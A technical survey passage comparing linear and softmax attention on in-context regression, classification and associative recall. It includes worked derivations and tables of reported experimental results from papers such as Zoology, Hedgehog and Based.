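Barnfield and colleagues also study training, with the sequence length fixed and the number of examples proportional to the dimension. After two gradient steps, the attention vector has a measurable overlap with the hidden signal, so tokens that carry the signal tend to get more weight. The trained attention model outperforms the linear classifiers and can perfectly fit larger datasets than they can.

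The two linear baselines differ from linear attention because their weights can't change with the input. One averages the tokens, and the other gives each position its own coefficients. Raw linear attention can adapt its weights to the input. If both of its vectors point in the signal's direction, its output is the sum of the tokens' squared projections onto that direction. One signal token adds θ² to this sum on average, while the noise makes the sum vary by about √(2L). Linear attention therefore needs θ to grow only slightly faster than the fourth root of L. With 10,000 tokens and θ = 25, its error would be below 2%, compared with 45% for averaging. Softmax attention can still work with a weaker signal on long sequences, but its advantage over linear attention is much smaller than the comparison with linear classifiers suggests.

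## In-context regression and classification

Linear attention can match softmax attention when every example in the prompt helps determine the answer. The standard case is in-context linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of an input vector xᵢ and a label yᵢ = b·xᵢ, and the model has to predict the label of a new input, the query x_q. The coefficients b change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. Usually no example has the same label as the query, so the model cannot copy the answer from the prompt.

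### Linear attention as a step of gradient descent

A common way to estimate b is to start from the guess b̂ = 0 and reduce the squared error ½Σᵢ(b̂·xᵢ − yᵢ)² by gradient descent. At zero the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives

b̂ = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the query is

b̂·x_q = η Σᵢ (xᵢ·x_q) yᵢ

This is raw linear attention with the inputs as keys, the labels as values and η as a scale on the output. The state is the estimate of b before scaling.

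Suppose b = (2, −1) and the query is (3, 1), so the correct label is 5.

| Input | Label | Score with the query | Score times label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The last column sums to 15, and a step size of 1/3 gives 5. One-hot attention to the highest score would return 1. No softmax average of these labels can exceed 3, so a softmax head also has to scale up its output to reach 5.

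One step is enough here because the four inputs cover both dimensions evenly. Without the last example, the coverage is uneven and the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ becomes (3, 0). Linear attention then predicts 0 for the query (0, 1) at any step size, although the correct label is −1. With step size 1/2, a second step of gradient descent moves the prediction to −0.75.

Von Oswald and colleagues published this construction in 2023. They also found that transformers trained on simple regression tasks behave much like gradient descent, as *In-Context Learning in Linear vs. Quadratic Attention Models* (Goel, Kohli and Somvanshi, 2026) recounts. Ahn and colleagues, and separately Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, then studied what training converges to. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) reports that they showed the best linear-attention models for such tasks perform preconditioned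 gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix before each step, with one step per layer. If the inputs have the same covariance matrix C in every prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches Cb on long prompts. The trained layer multiplies this average by C⁻¹, which leaves b.

A fixed matrix cannot correct for a covariance that changes between prompts. In *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026) study inputs with covariance I + mmᵀ, where each prompt has its own vector m. In their task, the best coefficients are the long-run average of yᵢxᵢ divided by 1 + |m|². A fixed scale would be enough if m had the same length in every prompt. They prove that when the length varies, no single attention layer with finitely many heads reaches the best predictor, even on an infinitely long prompt. Softmax does not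 help, because on this data a softmax head computes the same function as a linear one when the prompt is infinitely long.

### Softmax attention on long Gaussian prompts

With infinitely many Gaussian tokens, the exponential in softmax attention does not change the answer, although one would expect it to by favouring the examples most similar to the query.

Suppose each token is a single number z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and softmax weights it by exp(uz), where u depends on the query. The density of the tokens is proportional to exp(−z²/2σ²). Multiplying the density by the weight and completing the square gives

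exp(−z²/2σ² + uz) = exp(−(z − σ²u)²/2σ²) · exp(σ²u²/2)

The last factor is the same for every token and cancels in the normalisation. This leaves the original bell curve shifted by σ²u, so softmax attention returns σ²u. Linear attention returns the average of (uz)z, which is also σ²u.

In several dimensions, the shift is Cu, where C is the covariance and u is the query direction. In the regression task, an input and its label are jointly Gaussian, and the label part of the shift is b·Cu, where b is the vector of regression weights. Setting u = C⁻¹x_q makes the label part b·x_q, which is the correct answer for the query input x_q.

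Raising the inverse temperature moves the bell curve further out but does not make it narrower. An infinite prompt always contains tokens with higher scores, so softmax never concentrates on a single token.

The result depends on the tokens having a Gaussian distribution. Suppose they instead form two equally large clusters around −3 and 3, each with variance 1. Gabet and colleagues derive a general formula for such mixtures, in which softmax attention adds a linear term to a softmax-weighted average of the cluster centres. For these two clusters, softmax attention gives u + 3·tanh(3u), while linear attention gives 10u. At u = 0.1, softmax attention gives 0.97 and linear attention gives 1. At u = 1, they give 4.0 and 10, because softmax attention puts over 99% of its weight on the cluster around 3.

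### The effective number of examples

Real prompts are finite, and softmax weights can make them effectively much shorter. A standard measure of how many examples a weighted average uses is the effective sample size, (Σᵢwᵢ)²/Σᵢwᵢ². It equals N for equal weights and 1 for one-hot weights. If the scores are Gaussian with variance s², the average of exp(score) is exp(s²/2) and the average of its square is exp(2s²), so the effective sample size is about

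N·exp(s²) / exp(2s²) = N·exp(−s²)

With 1,000 examples, the effective sample size is 368 when the score variance s² is 1, 135 when it is 2 and 18 when it is 4. The formula is only a rough approximation once s² exceeds about half of ln N, because a few of the largest scores then dominate the sums. The Gaussian result requires a large effective sample size, so it fails when the prompt is short or the scores vary widely.

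This matters for regression because its scores are naturally large. If C is the identity, setting u = x_q gives a score variance of |x_q|², which is about d. In 20 dimensions, a single effective example would then require about 500 million real ones. The model can avoid this by shrinking all scores by some factor and enlarging the output by the same factor, which leaves the infinite-prompt answer unchanged. But enlarging the output also enlarges the noise, including the average label, which is not exactly zero in a finite prompt.

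For long prompts and many dimensions, these two effects make the squared error of a softmax head about exp(s²)/s² times that of linear attention. This ratio is smallest at s² = 1, where it is 2.7, so even there a single softmax head needs almost three times as many examples for the same accuracy. Two softmax heads can avoid most of this penalty if they use opposite queries and the model subtracts one output from the other. The average label then cancels, and the scores can be much smaller. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports von Oswald and colleagues' finding that a single linear head matched or outperformed two-head softmax attention on linear regression.

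### Theory and experiments on linear regression

Boursier and Boyer (2026) prove in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* that the infinite-prompt result also describes long finite prompts. For a prompt of length N, the expected squared distance between the finite-prompt and infinite-prompt outputs is at most proportional to ln(N)/Nᶜ. The exponent c depends on the dimension and the attention matrices, so convergence can be slow. They prove similar bounds for the gradients, which lets them compare entire training runs. For any ε > 0, training a softmax layer on long enough prompts ends with a risk at most ε above that of training on infinite prompts. For noiseless linear regression, the infinite-prompt risk is zero.

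The theorem does not specify how long the prompts must be, and it assumes that training starts from small matrices with a particular block structure. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) had already obtained explicit rates in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, but only for inputs with identity covariance. They also found that when the task consisted of several independent regressions, training assigned each head to one of them, and the best single head had an error larger by a factor equal to the number of heads.

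Boursier and Boyer then trained single-layer models on five-dimensional inputs with label noise of variance 0.1. Linear attention, with its output divided by the prompt length, had a lower risk than softmax throughout, but the gap narrowed as the prompts got longer, and both risks approached the noise level. The two models' parameters also followed increasingly similar paths during training. Both findings fit the calculation above, in which softmax uses its examples less efficiently but converges to the same predictor.

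Goel and colleagues compared deeper softmax and linear attention models in February 2026. Each prompt had ten noiseless examples in five dimensions. The linear attention used squared ReLU features and kept the denominator. Both kinds of model had feed-forward layers and four heads per attention layer. The squared error was divided by the number of dimensions, so always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1, while ordinary least squares gives 0.

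| Layers | Test loss with softmax attention | Test loss with linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 ± 0.069 | 0.743 ± 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.089 ± 0.010 | 0.096 ± 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.037 ± 0.004 | 0.030 ± 0.003 |

The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. The six-layer softmax model had 17.6 million parameters, compared with 4.75 million in the linear one, and Goel and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and training length separately for each kind of model. The results show that the two kinds perform about equally well on this task, but not which is better.

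Depth mattered much more than the type of attention. Goel and colleagues say the one-layer models did poorly because a single layer can take only one gradient step. However, one step with the best step size would give a loss of 0.375 in this task, so neither one-layer model learned to do even that.

### Nonlinear functions

Raw linear attention compresses the examples into a single vector, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and uses it for every query. A softmax head can retrieve a different summary for each query, as *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) points out. The difference matters when the labels are not a linear function of the inputs.

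Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, study labels of the form f(b·x) with Gaussian inputs. If b·x has variance 1, the average of yᵢxᵢ on a long prompt is proportional to a₁b, where a₁ is the average of g·f(g) over a standard normal number g. The average therefore keeps only the part of f that correlates with a straight line through the origin. They show that the rest of f has the same effect as extra label noise. It leaves an error that neither longer prompts nor more training tasks can remove.

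The share of the label variance that linear attention cannot explain depends on f. It is about 7% for the hyperbolic tangent and about 15% for the sine. For f(x) = x², a₁ is zero, so linear attention learns nothing about b, however many examples it has.

Softmax attention does not have this limit, even with Gaussian inputs. Its weights shift the Gaussian distribution of inputs so that it is centred on the query, and the output is the average of f over the shifted distribution. For the sine, this average is 0.61·sin(b·x_q), and multiplying it by a fixed output scale of 1.65 recovers the sine exactly. Softmax and linear attention therefore agree on Gaussian inputs only if the labels are also linear. However, the score variance is again |x_q|², so the number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension.

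### An attention window that adapts to the task

Collins and colleagues study what softmax attention learns when the functions may be nonlinear and the labels noisy. In the simplest version of their task, all inputs have length 1, so the softmax weights depend only on the distance between example and query. The head averages the labels of nearby examples, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. The averaging window has a radius of about 1/√c, where c is the inverse temperature learned in training.

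The best radius r balances the error from including distant examples against the error from noisy labels. If the function changes by at most L per unit of distance, its values within the window differ from the value at the query by up to Lr, adding a squared error of up to L²r². For a prompt of N examples with d-dimensional inputs, the window contains a number of examples roughly proportional to N·rᵈ, so averaging labels with noise variance σ² leaves a variance of about σ²/(N·rᵈ). The best radius is therefore smaller for steep functions and long prompts, and larger for noisy labels.

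For functions made of two linear pieces joined at a kink, Collins and colleagues prove that the best c lies between Λ^(1/(d+2)) and Λ^(2/(d+2)), up to constant factors, where Λ = NL²/σ². The window therefore changes slowly with the number of examples. In five dimensions, 100 times as many examples would raise c by a factor of only 1.9 to 3.7 at these rates.

Averaging and lookup are the two extremes of this scale. If every function in training is constant, the best window covers the whole prompt with equal weights. If the functions change rapidly and the prompt is the only source of information about them, attending only to the nearest example is best. Most tasks fall in between and need relaxed sparsity.

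Experiments in five dimensions agreed with the theory. Collins and colleagues varied L from 0 to 3.2, the noise level from 0 to 10, and the number of examples from 5 to 500. The learned scores grew with L and the number of examples, but they grew more slowly when the labels were noisier.

The model learned little about the functions beyond their steepness. Whether it was trained on linear, kinked or cosine functions with L = 1, it performed about equally well on all three kinds. A model trained on linear functions with L = 1 predicted cosines with L = 1 much better than models trained on cosines that were ten times flatter or steeper. A window of fixed width therefore fails when the steepness changes, even if the type of function stays the same.

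Linear attention has no window like that of softmax attention, because a query vector with a larger norm does not sharpen its weights. Collins and colleagues prove that linear attention's error on the kinked functions is at least proportional to L² whatever its parameters, while softmax attention's error keeps falling as the prompt gets longer.

The proof concerns raw linear attention, and much of the error comes from a simpler weakness. Negating the query negates the output, so this version cannot represent the random constant offsets of the functions in this task. In five dimensions, the labels have a variance of 0.40L², and raw linear attention has an error of at least 0.37L². The "1 + score" version supplies the offset by adding the average label to the output. On long prompts without noise, its error can fall to about 0.01L². Softmax attention still eventually has a lower error, because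 only a narrowing window can follow the kink, but the gap is far smaller than the lower bound suggests.

### Classification from examples

In classification, the labels are categories and the model outputs a probability for each. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) place five random class directions on the unit sphere for each prompt. Every example is a point on the sphere and belongs to the class with the nearest direction. The model sees 20 examples per class but not the directions, and has to classify a new point.

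One step of gradient descent from zero again has the form of linear attention. All classes start with the same probability, so each example raises the logit of its own class and lowers all logits by a common amount, which the final softmax cancels. The logit of a class is then proportional to the sum of the scores of its examples.

Softmax attention replaces these scores with exp(−|xᵢ − x_q|²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the window, and divides each exponential by their sum. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the exponential as kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a more flexible, nonlinear classifier. The division acts as a step size that depends on the prompt and the query, and is smaller where many examples surround the query.

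Suppose one query has two examples in its window, both from class A, and another has twelve from class A and eight from class B. With a fixed step size, class A's lead is proportional to the difference in counts, which is 2 for the first query and 4 for the second, so the prediction is more confident for the second query even though its examples are mixed. With softmax, the lead is proportional to the difference in shares, which is 1 for the first query and 0.2 for the second, so the prediction is more confident for the first.

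In five dimensions, the trained linear model gave nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and the trained softmax model nearly the same as the adaptive kernel step. To separate the two advantages of softmax, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four models:

| Model | Window width fitted to the task | Step size adapts to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | No | No |
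| Softmax attention with σ² = 1 | No | Yes |
| Kernel gradient descent | Yes | No |
| Full softmax attention | Yes | Yes |

Kernel gradient descent was about as accurate as full softmax attention, but its loss was higher because its confidence was less appropriate. The adaptive step size helped little when the window width was wrong. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on the width, and the adaptive step mainly improves the predicted probabilities.

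Linear attention did worst on classes squeezed into small, crowded regions. Even if the prompt contains an exact copy of the query, nearby points from another class can outweigh it. For example, the copy has a score of 1, while ten points at 30 degrees from the query have a combined score of 8.7. Softmax with an inverse temperature of 50 would give the copy 99% of the weight among these eleven points.

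Some softmax models learned to attend to the most distant examples, rather than to similar ones, and rule out their classes.

A linear classifier can solve this task perfectly, although Dragutinović and colleagues call it highly nonlinear. On a sphere, the nearest class direction is the one with the highest inner product, so the classifier only needs the five directions as its weights. One gradient step instead uses the sum of each class's examples, which can point away from the class direction. Linear attention fails here partly because it takes only a single step, and the comparison includes only one-layer models.

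Other classification tasks need no selection. Gabet and colleagues consider two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, for which the best classifier is linear. On an infinite prompt, a softmax head computes a linear function plus one S-shaped term, and the best solutions make that term zero or constant. Gabet and colleagues prove that training has no bad local minima, but their proof doesn't cover the case where the two class means are mirror images of each other.

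Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, analyse linear attention on a similar task with random labels. The probability that an example belongs to class 1 follows an S-shaped function of b·x, so the true logit is linear in the query. In high dimensions, they find that the model's logit is the true logit times a constant, plus Gaussian noise. The noise comes from the limited number of examples in the prompt and the limited number of training prompts. The variance due to the limited number of examples halves when the prompt doubles in length. With unlimited examples and training prompts, and no regularisation, linear attention recovers the true logit.

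More training prompts do not always make the probabilities more reliable, because the model can switch between too little and too much confidence. In 32 dimensions, a trained softmax attention model had a lower loss than the theory gives for linear attention when both used about 5,000 training prompts, but a higher loss at about 20,000.

### Why results on regression do not carry over to recall

Theorists often study linear attention because it is easier to analyse. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), for instance, replaces softmax with linear attention, and *Context Collapse* calls the linear version "simplified yet representative". This simplification is justified for linear regression, but linear attention behaves in the opposite way on associative recall.

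In regression, all the labels follow one rule with d unknown coefficients, so every new example gives more information about the same coefficients. Overlap between an example's input and the query helps because similar inputs have similar labels. In recall, the values are unrelated, so every new pair is one more thing to remember, and any overlap between keys is crosstalk. For random inputs, linear attention's noise-to-signal ratio is about d/N in regression and N/d in recall. The table uses d = 64.

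| Examples in the prompt | Relative noise in regression | Relative noise in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 640 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 6,400 | 0.01 | 100 |

Longer prompts improve regression but worsen recall. Rysmakhanov and colleagues prove that longer test prompts always reduce the error in their classification task, but warn that this probably depends on linear attention's explicit averaging. It also depends on all the examples in a prompt sharing one rule.

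The large-prompt theorem does not apply to recall either. It describes a prompt by the distribution of its tokens, and Boursier and Boyer draw the query independently of the prompt. In recall, the query matches one key, whose share of the distribution shrinks to zero as the prompt grows, so the limit drops the token that holds the answer. Proofs that linear attention can learn regression by gradient descent likewise do not establish how many unrelated pairs its state can hold. The rank limit also applies to the delta rule, which takes one gradient step after each example.

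In-context learning thus needs sharper selection the less the examples share a rule that the model can represent. Linear regression and classification with a single linear boundary need no sharp selection. The model must select a group of examples when the data are clustered, and a neighbourhood of examples when the function is curved. This neighbourhood should be narrower when the function is steeper and the labels are less noisy. Recall of unrelated pairs needs the sharpest selection, because even the nearest key is useless unless it matches the query.

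## Associative recall in small trained models

Associative recall became the standard test of linear attention after *Zoology*, the 2023 paper that introduced MQAR, traced most of the gap between attention and cheaper architectures to a small group of tokens. Arora and colleagues trained language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large text collection. Most of the cheaper models were gated convolutions such as Hyena, H3 and RWKV. These combine tokens with weights that depend on the distance between them and not on their content, then multiply the result by other features of the input. Even the best of them had a higher perplexity than softmax attention, by 2.1 points at 70 million parameters and 0.35 at 360 million. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

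### Rare word pairs in natural text

To locate the gap, Arora and colleagues picked out tokens that a model could predict by recall. A token qualifies if it completes a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the passage, such as the second "Rice" in a text that mentions Tim Rice twice. The pair must also occur at most 1,250 times in the training data, which excludes pairs like "of the" that a model can memorise. In the Pile, 6.4% of tokens qualified, but in 2026 Lindqvist and Orvieto counted only 1.7% in newer training data.

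The share of the gap due to these tokens is their loss difference times their frequency, divided by the overall loss difference and capped at 100%. For a Hyena model with 158 million parameters, the loss on rare repeated pairs was 0.84 higher than for an attention model. Multiplying this by their frequency, 0.064, gives 0.054, slightly more than the overall difference of 0.052, so the share is 100%. Across nine convolution models with about 70 to 360 million parameters, the share averaged 82% and ranged from 58% to 100%. For the Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters, it was 40%, but perplexity on these tokens was still 3.43, compared with 2.41 for an attention model one twentieth its size.

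The 82% figure describes gated convolutions, not linear attention. The model in the study most similar to linear attention was RetNet, whose state decays at a fixed rate and which adds attention within short chunks. At 152 million parameters, RetNet had a perplexity of 3.01 on rare repeated pairs, against 2.16 for softmax attention. Both had a perplexity of 12.45 on all other tokens, so RetNet's gap also came from recall. The study counts only exact repetitions, so recall of a synonym or a paraphrase falls under "other tokens".

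In a further experiment, Arora and colleagues found causal evidence by adding softmax attention to three layers of a convolution model with about 360 million parameters, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the passage. Perplexity on rare repeated pairs fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the 1.98 of full attention. Adding attention at random positions instead gave a perplexity of 6.17.

### The MQAR test

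MQAR reproduces this situation with random tokens. Half of its 8,192-token vocabulary serves as keys and the other half as values. Each sequence starts with key-value pairs and later repeats every key, and the model has to predict the matching value each time. For example, after A 4 B 3 C 6, the keys C, A and B should produce 6, 4 and 3. Short distances between a pair and its query are more common than long ones, as in natural text. A small model cannot give each of the 8,192 tokens its own orthogonal direction, as it could in earlier tests with vocabularies of fewer than 50 tokens.

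*Zoology* tested models with two layers on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Softmax attention solved the task at every length with a width of 64, where width is the number of entries in each token's vector. The gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. RetNet needed more width as the number of pairs grew.

The paper also proves that attention can solve MQAR without softmax. The proof gives each token a one-hot vector, so the keys are orthonormal, which they were not in the experiments.

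The test is still in use. *Memory by Design* (2026) trains on the same generator, with up to 64 pairs in 256 tokens.

### Entropy and monotonicity

*The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) proposes low entropy and monotonicity as properties of softmax attention that linear attention lacks.

The entropy of a set of attention weights is −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ. It is 0 for one-hot weights and ln N for N equal weights, which is 4.85 for 128 tokens. Attention is monotonic if a key's weight rises whenever its inner product with the query rises. Many feature maps violate this. For example, with ReLU features and the query (1, −1), the key (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with the query and gets an unnormalised weight of 1. The key (0, −2) has a larger inner product, 2, but gets a weight of 0 because ReLU sets its only nonzero entry to 0.

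Zhang and colleagues tested low entropy on a simpler recall task than MQAR. The vocabulary had 40 tokens, each sequence was 128 tokens long, and the only query came at the end. Each pair appeared about three times. The models had four layers with four heads of 64 dimensions, and differed only in their attention.

To test monotonicity, they took a BERT language model already trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, replaced its softmax attention with linear attention, and continued training it. The score is a correlation scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

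| Attention | Recall accuracy | BERT after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (original) | 100% | 58.8 |
| elu + 1 | 17% | 28.1 |
| Performer (random features) | 17% | 24.7 |
| cosFormer (favours nearby tokens) | 17% | 39.9 |
| Exponential, exponent 1 | Failed | 45.9 |
| Exponential, exponent 2 | Solved | 50.0 |
| Second-order Taylor series | 100% | 58.4 |
| Hedgehog | 100% | 59.2 |

In the recall task, the models that failed had much higher entropy than those that succeeded. Limited capacity does not explain why elu + 1 failed, since it has 64 features per head for at most 40 different keys. Three models all scored 17%, which suggests that they found the same shortcut, such as naming a common value, rather than retrieving some of the pairs.

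The exponential map in the table applies exp(t·x) to each entry x of a query or key, where t is the exponent. Unlike softmax, it takes the exponential before the inner product, so the number of features stays finite. The unnormalised weight is Σₐ exp(t(qₐ + kₐ)), where a runs over the entries. As t grows, the largest sum qₐ + kₐ dominates the weight.

Suppose there are 20 keys with 64 entries each. Every key has a 2 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, and the query equals one of the keys. The matching key has an unnormalised weight of exp(4t) + 63, and each of the other keys has 2·exp(2t) + 62. At t = 1, the matching key gets 7% of the total weight and the entropy is 2.99, almost the maximum of 3.00. At t = 2, it gets 48% and the entropy falls to 2.2.

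### A feature map trained to imitate softmax

The Taylor map had both properties, but with 64-dimensional heads it needs about 4,000 features. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed Hedgehog, a learned map with only 128. It multiplies the query or key by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset b, and takes exponentials of the result and of its negative:

φ(x) = [exp(Wx + b), exp(−Wx − b)]

The negative half of the exponential map helps make a key's weight increase with its inner product with the query. In the ReLU example, the map without this half also gives less weight to the key with the larger inner product, 2.8 against 7.8. With the negative half included, W as the identity and b = 0, that key gets more weight, 23.2 against 10.6.

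Converting an existing model takes two stages. The first trains only the feature maps and keeps all the original parameters fixed. For each query, it compares the softmax and linear weights on the same keys and minimises the cross-entropy −Σᵢ wᵢ(softmax) ln wᵢ(linear), which is lowest when the two sets of weights agree. The second stage trains the model on its task as usual. The first stage still has to compute all pairwise softmax weights, so the conversion reduces computation only when the converted model runs.

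Conversion worked well on the tasks of the time. Converted BERT models kept an average of 99.3% of their original performance on eight language-understanding tasks. An image classifier reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet after conversion, compared with 80.3% before. GPT-2 with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 16.7 on Wikipedia articles after conversion, compared with 15.8 for the softmax version with the same kind of fine-tuning. Converted Llama-2 7B had a word-overlap score of 47.4 on summarising dialogues, compared with 51.1 for the softmax version and 2.8 for an earlier conversion method.

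The gap was larger for models trained from scratch. On the same Wikipedia articles, Hedgehog had a perplexity of 20.8, compared with 18.6 for softmax and 25.6 for elu + 1.

None of these conversion tasks required finding a single fact far back in a long prompt. *LoLA* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2025) tested this on LoLCATs-8B, a conversion of Llama-3.1-8B that combines a Hedgehog-style feature map with softmax attention to the latest 64 tokens. The converted model scored 73.6% on a commonsense test, compared with 73.9% for the original. But it retrieved a passkey from a text of about 4,000 tokens only 0.6% of the time, while the original always succeeded. Even at 1,024 tokens, the length of its training sequences, LoLCATs-8B scored below 8% on all three versions of the passkey test.

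### Does low entropy cause good recall?

The link between entropy and recall in the Hedgehog experiments is mostly a correlation across feature maps that also differ in other ways. The Taylor map, for instance, has about 65 times as many features as elu + 1. It is also unclear whether low entropy causes good recall or results from it, because the entropies come from trained models. A model that has learned to find the right token will have more concentrated weights than one that has not.

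Doubling the exponent is the closest thing to an intervention, since it changes only one number. But exp(2x) is the exponent-1 map applied to 2x, so a model with exponent 1 could produce the same attention weights by doubling the matrices that produce its queries and keys. Both versions can therefore represent the same solutions, and the failure at exponent 1 must come from training.

The training set-up makes such a failure plausible. Zhang and colleagues tried only two learning rates, 0.01 and 0.0001. They also stopped each run after ten epochs without improvement in validation loss, which could end it during the plateau that often comes before a sudden improvement in recall. Hedgehog's own map starts with exponent 1, plus the negative half, and solved the task when trained from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that sharper weights at the start can help training find a solution,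 but not that every solution needs them.

In the example with 20 keys, the matching key has the highest weight even at exponent 1, at 0.075 compared with 0.049 for each of the others. If all the values are different, a large enough output scale turns this difference into a high probability for the right answer.

Evidence from MQAR also weakens the link. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) compared feature maps by their accuracy at a given state size. The elu + 1 map, which scored 17% in the Hedgehog test, was among the best, along with ReLU and the Taylor map.

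It is also unclear whether imitating softmax more closely improves recall. McDermott and colleagues gave LoLCATs a small store for exact keys and values and compared rules for filling it. At 512 tokens, storing the keys whose softmax weights the linear map approximated worst gave at most 20% accuracy in the passkey test. Using the same space for the most recent tokens gave 29%. They take this as a hint that approximating softmax better should not be the main objective.

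Low entropy is therefore a useful sign that a head has learned to select, and probably a useful starting condition for training. The conversion scores are separate evidence, because a pretrained model's queries and keys have adapted to softmax, so a map that preserves their ranking disturbs the model less whether or not the task requires recall.

### Recall and state size

Arora and colleagues trained models on MQAR sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs, then tested them on 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Softmax attention had perfect accuracy. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always gave better recall. They also proved that a recurrent model needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the sequence length.

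Recall depended on more than state size. With states of equal size, the convolution models H3 and Hyena did much worse at recall than Mamba, a recurrent model closely related to linear attention that uses each token to set how much of its state to keep.

Their own architecture, Based, combines linear attention over the whole text with softmax attention over only the latest 64 tokens. The linear part shrinks queries and keys to 16 entries, then expands them into 153 second-order Taylor features. On its own, linear attention did poorly at recall. Arora and colleagues suspect that it is too imprecise to compare neighbouring tokens, which a model must do to connect a value with the key just before it. The softmax window handles these local comparisons.

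They then trained language models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. In the table, document extraction means finding requested facts in regulatory documents.

| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity on rare repeated pairs | Document extraction | Commonsense average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Transformer | 7.26 | 1.74 | 73.2% | 47.6% |
| Based | 7.43 | 1.87 | 24.4% | 46.7% |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 1.96 | 12.9% | 46.8% |

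The three models differed by about one point on commonsense questions but by up to 60 points on extraction. Based narrowed the perplexity gap on rare repeated pairs but still extracted only a third as many facts as the Transformer. However, it generated text up to 24 times as fast.

In ablations at 360 million parameters, recall depended on more than state size. Enlarging the state by increasing the number of features from 45 to 561 lowered perplexity on rare repeated pairs from 2.18 to 2.00. Extraction accuracy, however, did not rise consistently with state size. It was 12.8% with 45 features, 11.7% with 153, 20.9% with 325 and 12.9% with 561. Removing the short convolutions that some layers used lowered accuracy from 11.7% to 2.4%, and removing the decay of old entries lowered it to 1.7%, although neither change made the state smaller. Removing the softmax window lowered accuracy by only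 1.5 points.

### The gap at 7 billion parameters

Larger models showed the same split between general language ability and retrieval. In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained four architectures at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese. LLaMA uses softmax attention, and the other three are linear designs. TNL is linear attention whose state decays at a fixed rate, cosFormer2 is linear attention without decay, and HGRN2 is a recurrent network whose decay depends on the input.

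The retrieval test hid a question together with its answer in a long text and then asked the question again, so the model could match the exact wording. The results at 7 billion parameters were:

| Model | Commonsense average | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 56.7 | 15.2 | 59.7 |
| TNL | 58.6 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| HGRN2 | 58.8 | 13.8 | 30.8 |
| cosFormer2 | 57.9 | 13.5 | 23.6 |

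All three linear models did slightly better than LLaMA on the general measures but reached only about a third to a half of its retrieval score. The gap did not shrink steadily as the models grew. TNL scored 28.0 with 1 billion parameters, 11.1 with 3 billion and 20.5 with 7 billion. At 1 billion parameters, doubling the training context to 16,000 tokens doubled LLaMA's retrieval ability, but the linear models still could not retrieve from longer contexts.

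Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed-size state, but their experiments do not rule out that the linear models failed to learn retrieval during training. They used the same learning rate, 0.0003, for every architecture and size. This did not harm the linear models' general language scores, but it may have been less suitable for learning retrieval.

### How far recall depends on optimisation

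The scores from 2023 and 2024 apply to particular models and training recipes, and later work has shown that the recipes mattered a great deal. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) repeated the MQAR experiments with many more learning rates, in a study of over 3,000 training runs. Softmax attention worked across a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena stayed near zero accuracy at most rates and came close to perfect accuracy at a few.

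*Zoology* had tried four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01, each about 4.6 times the one before, so it could have missed a narrow range of effective rates between two of them. With the finer grid, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width, which earlier results had suggested it could not do. Hyena also improved but still did clearly worse than attention at small widths.

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the architectures differ mainly in how easily they train rather than in what they can express. Their results support this for Mamba on lists of this size. A fixed-size state still limits recall on longer lists, and in their own experiments recurrent models improved with width.

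Both effects also appeared in a copying test, where the model had to reproduce a whole string of tokens. Mamba again succeeded only in a narrow range of learning rates. With 12 layers and a width of 1,024, its accuracy was 0%. Doubling the number of layers raised accuracy to 16%, while increasing the width to 1,408 instead raised it to 100%, although both larger models had 150 million parameters. Comparing architectures at equal parameter counts can therefore be misleading if the extra parameters are used to add layers.

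Softmax attention can form sharp weights, but in a single-layer model this is not enough for recall. One-layer softmax attention scored 2% on MQAR at any width, while one-layer Mamba scored 99%. The attention layer had no information about which key came before each value. Adding a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, raised its accuracy to 99%.

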